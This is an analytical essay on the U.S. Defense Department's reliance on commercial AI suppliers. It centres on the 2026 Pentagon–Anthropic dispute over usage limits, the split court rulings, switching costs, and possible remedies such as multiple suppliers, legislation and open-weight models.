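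Sullivan and Steckler disagree less than it seems, because giving people a chatbot is very different from putting AI in a weapon. An office worker can open GenAI.mil on an existing computer, check the answer and ignore it if it's wrong. Adding AI to a command system changes how people make decisions in combat, and they may not be ready to rely on it. In 2024, while American ships were fighting the Houthis in Yemen, a Navy captain put off an AI software update because of doubts about using it in battle. Maven shows that such systems can spread once commanders trust them. An autonomous weapon needs that trust too, along with hardware, training, spare parts and rules for when it may fire.

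Hardware poses an obstacle to adopting AI that Sayler does not list. Chinese companies make 90% of the drones on the American commercial market, and the United States restricts Chinese parts in its weapons. One manufacturer said building drones in the United States costs "literally 100 times more". DOD can buy from commercial leaders such as Google and Palantir, but the leading makers of small drones are Chinese.

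## What commercial origins mean for control over military use

A company with a large civilian market can limit what a military does with its product by refusing the work, attaching conditions to the sale, or changing the next version. A contractor that sells mainly to the armed forces formally has the same rights, but using them could put it out of business. DOD controls the GPS signal, but an AI company decides whether to supply DOD with its next model.

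Sayler's main example of refusal is Google, which left Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, as Toh and Mullins recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026). Sayler also reports a contrary pledge from Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, to keep supporting DOD. Google's refusal did little lasting damage to Maven because Palantir quickly took over the contract. Google itself now supplies GenAI.mil, and in 2026 it agreed to let DOD use its models on classified systems. A company's position can change with its management, staff and market, so a pledge like Bezos's could change too.

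### The Anthropic dispute

The AI company Anthropic accepted military work. American defense and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 DOD awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Anthropic's terms for DOD were looser than its civilian ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". DOD's security agency granted the company a Top Secret clearance while those limits were in force, after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history in detail.

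In fall 2025, DOD and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and DOD told Anthropic to drop all its limits and permit "all lawful uses". (The Congressional Research Service, which gives the phrase as "all lawful purposes", cites press reports that the demand arose after Anthropic asked how DOD was using Claude.) Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every DOD contract for AI services.

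Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, DOD would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets DOD exclude a supplier's products. DOD might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Amodei refused on February 26.

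The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave DOD and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". In early March DOD formally made the designation under two separate laws and gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Talks were still under way on March 4, when Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

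### The arguments for each side

DOD's first argument is that the president and Congress, who decide how the armed forces may fight, are accountable to voters, while the head of an AI company is not. Michael said the military's rules can't be "in the hands of one private company". DOD also argues that commanders need to know before an operation that their tools will work. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had expected DOD to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told DOD that the company had no objection to it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that when the military depends on a product, a supplier that reserves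 control over its lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

Anthropic's argument about weapons mainly concerns what its product can do. Amodei thought autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but that current models were too unreliable to run them and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He agreed that DOD makes military decisions, and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He also repeatedly offered to help DOD move to another supplier.

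Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law may not protect much. This worry has precedent. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* points out that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a provision of surveillance law. The law on autonomous weapons is thin too. The main rules are in a DOD directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each target. DOD can rewrite the directive itself, as long as it tells Congress within 30 days.

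DOD's accountability argument is much better against the surveillance limit than against the weapons limit. If the law permits too much surveillance, Congress is the proper body to change it, and a company that writes a stricter rule into a contract is making policy. The weapons limit is a warning that a product isn't reliable enough for a given job, which manufacturers ordinarily give. Anthropic also had much less control than Hegseth implied by using the word "veto". It could not see what DOD typed into Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once DOD had it, so it had no technical means of enforcing either limit. DOD was also not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute over weapons was about future use.

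### The split rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the first designation that month and struck it down on August 27, along with Hegseth's order to contractors. The government had based that designation on a 2010 law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage national security systems. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its case rested on whether it could trust Anthropic.

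On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for DOD on the second designation, made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Judge Gregory Katsas found that DOD "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work DOD considered authorized (quoted in Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

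The rulings concern different laws, so both can remain in effect. DOD can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for DOD, but it can't bar those contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business.

The judges assessed the risk very differently, though. Lin stressed that a delivered model doesn't change and that DOD tests each new one before using it. Katsas's concern makes more sense for future models, because the company trains them and could build in a refusal. Testing gives DOD some protection, but testers can miss behavior they don't think to look for. But any supplier could build in a refusal, so DOD could cite the same fear against any company that bargains hard over terms.

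On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open when Krumins and Ligon last updated their case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in November. On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

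### Leverage and the cost of switching

DOD had little leverage as a customer. Its July 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if spent evenly. When the dispute came to a head in February 2026, Anthropic's run-rate revenue, an estimate of yearly revenue from current sales, was $14 billion, so DOD's share would have been about 0.7%. In May, Anthropic said its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), which would reduce DOD's share to about 0.2%.

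Refusing may even have helped the company with its civilian customers, which Lockheed did not have for its stealth aircraft. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store the day after Hegseth's announcement, and some people reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT because OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon.

DOD's main leverage came from the government's power over what its contractors buy. Hegseth's order to contractors threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue than the lost contract did, and some defense contractors stopped using Claude while others waited. The sales figures don't show how much harm the order could have done, because Judge Lin suspended it within a month.

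In June, the government also showed how quickly it can interrupt a company's civilian business. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer in response. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later.

DOD could also turn to Anthropic's rivals. By May 1, 2026, it had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. Hegseth had told Anthropic that DOD had many other vendors, and he was largely right as far as the terms of use were concerned.

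The February orders gave DOD control over the terms on which it buys AI much faster than they ended its reliance on the supplier it had rejected. The supplier's model, Claude, was the first frontier model on classified networks, and the military had built it into the Maven Smart System. The 180-day deadline for removing it passed in early September. In late October, Toh and Mullins still found it unclear whether DOD had an adequate replacement, and cited press reports that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The Congressional Research Service lists the cost of switching between models among its questions for Congress, and nobody has published a figure.

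Former defense officials and technology policy leaders told congressional committees that using legal power this way, to blacklist an American company, weakens the country's competitiveness and drives off investors. If they are right, DOD could end up with fewer suppliers and depend more on each one. But Reason's *The Pentagon is eating Silicon Valley* (2026) describes military money drawing technology companies back toward government contracts. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, counts at least $75 billion for AI-driven military programs since 2016. That much money gives DOD real influence over companies that specialize in defense, but far less over a company that earns nearly all its revenue elsewhere.

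### Whether commercial origin is the cause

Toh and Mullins think the dependence is much older than commercial AI. In their account, government planners in the Second World War decided what industry would make, who got scarce materials and what prices companies could charge. From the late 1970s, the government handed more technology development to private firms and gave up much of its own ability to build and maintain weapons and manage purchases. It expected competition to bring faster and cheaper innovation. But defense companies merged after the Cold War, competition shrank and costs did not fall. Toh and Mullins see AI as the latest stage of the same policy.

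The Maven Smart System is good evidence that DOD's dependence on Palantir results from its own choices, not from AI's civilian origins. Taxpayers paid to develop the system for military use, yet Palantir owns it and licenses it to the armed forces. DOD could have paid for the platform and kept the rights to it. The platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon AI chief quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). DOD has also increased its dependence through a memo, reported in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026), that orders agencies to find uses for Palantir's software.

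Privatization explains less about the dispute with Anthropic. A traditional defense contractor may charge too much and be nearly impossible to replace, but it has a strong reason to accept DOD's terms because it needs DOD's orders. Anthropic's commercial origin meant it had other customers, so it could refuse those terms. That freedom made the dispute more serious because the military had so little of its own to use instead, which decades of outsourcing help explain.

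### Remedies

DOD's quickest remedy is to buy from several suppliers, and the May agreements were a large step in that direction. This works if the models are interchangeable and the suppliers don't all set the same limits. If every company said its models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, though, DOD would have good reason to believe them. Competition among models helps DOD less when they all run on one company's platform, as in the Maven Smart System. CSET's *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence* considers whether breaking up the largest technology companies would help or hurt the Pentagon, and leaves the question open. A breakup could change DOD's access to innovation, because these companies control much of the data, computing power and talent behind American AI.

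Better contracts could make a break with a supplier less disruptive. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* proposes that the government always keep the right to freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one and continue essential operations if the relationship fails. DOD already had part of this with Claude, since Anthropic couldn't change or disable a delivered model. But a frozen model quickly becomes outdated, and the right to keep an old version doesn't oblige anyone to sell DOD a newer one. A writer for War on the Rocks would accept some dependence on commercial platforms as long as the military controls the definitions those platforms use to classify what they detect. This modest demand is probably realistic, because it doesn't require DOD to build a model.

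Legislation would settle who sets the limits. A law on surveillance or autonomous weapons would bind DOD whichever company it bought from, and suppliers would have less reason to write their own rules. As of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on DOD's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be. The options listed by the Congressional Research Service include writing DOD's directive on autonomous weapons into law and cutting off money for particular uses. By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges Congress to include safeguards in the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. Such a law would answer DOD's complaint about unelected executives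 better than an "any lawful use" clause, which leaves the limits where old laws put them. It would not make a supplier easier to replace.

DOD could also use open-weight models, which no supplier can withdraw. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, so DOD could run a copy on its own computers and modify it. But DOD would have to take over testing and maintenance, and give up whatever lead the closed models had at the time.

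A government-owned model would give DOD the most control, but it would be very expensive. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and oversee key parts of its AI systems, above all the data that models learn from and analyze, without breaking completely with commercial technology. They accept that this will be inefficient at first. Starting with data makes sense because the data comes largely from the military's own operations and would remain useful whichever model DOD chose.

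### Copying by rivals

Commercial models also make it harder to keep a military advantage secret. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can copy the abilities of the public models underlying Pentagon systems without breaking into those systems. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them, a method that could not have been used to copy the F-117. A rival that distilled a public model would copy only part of the advantage, because it would still lack DOD's data, its modifications and its experience in using the system.

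The government can try to limit access, as it did with export controls in June. Some analysts saw the controls as an attempt to keep Mythos from the Chinese government. But they also cut off American customers and reportedly renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology. Open-weight models make access even harder to limit, because a rival can download them instead of having to imitate them.
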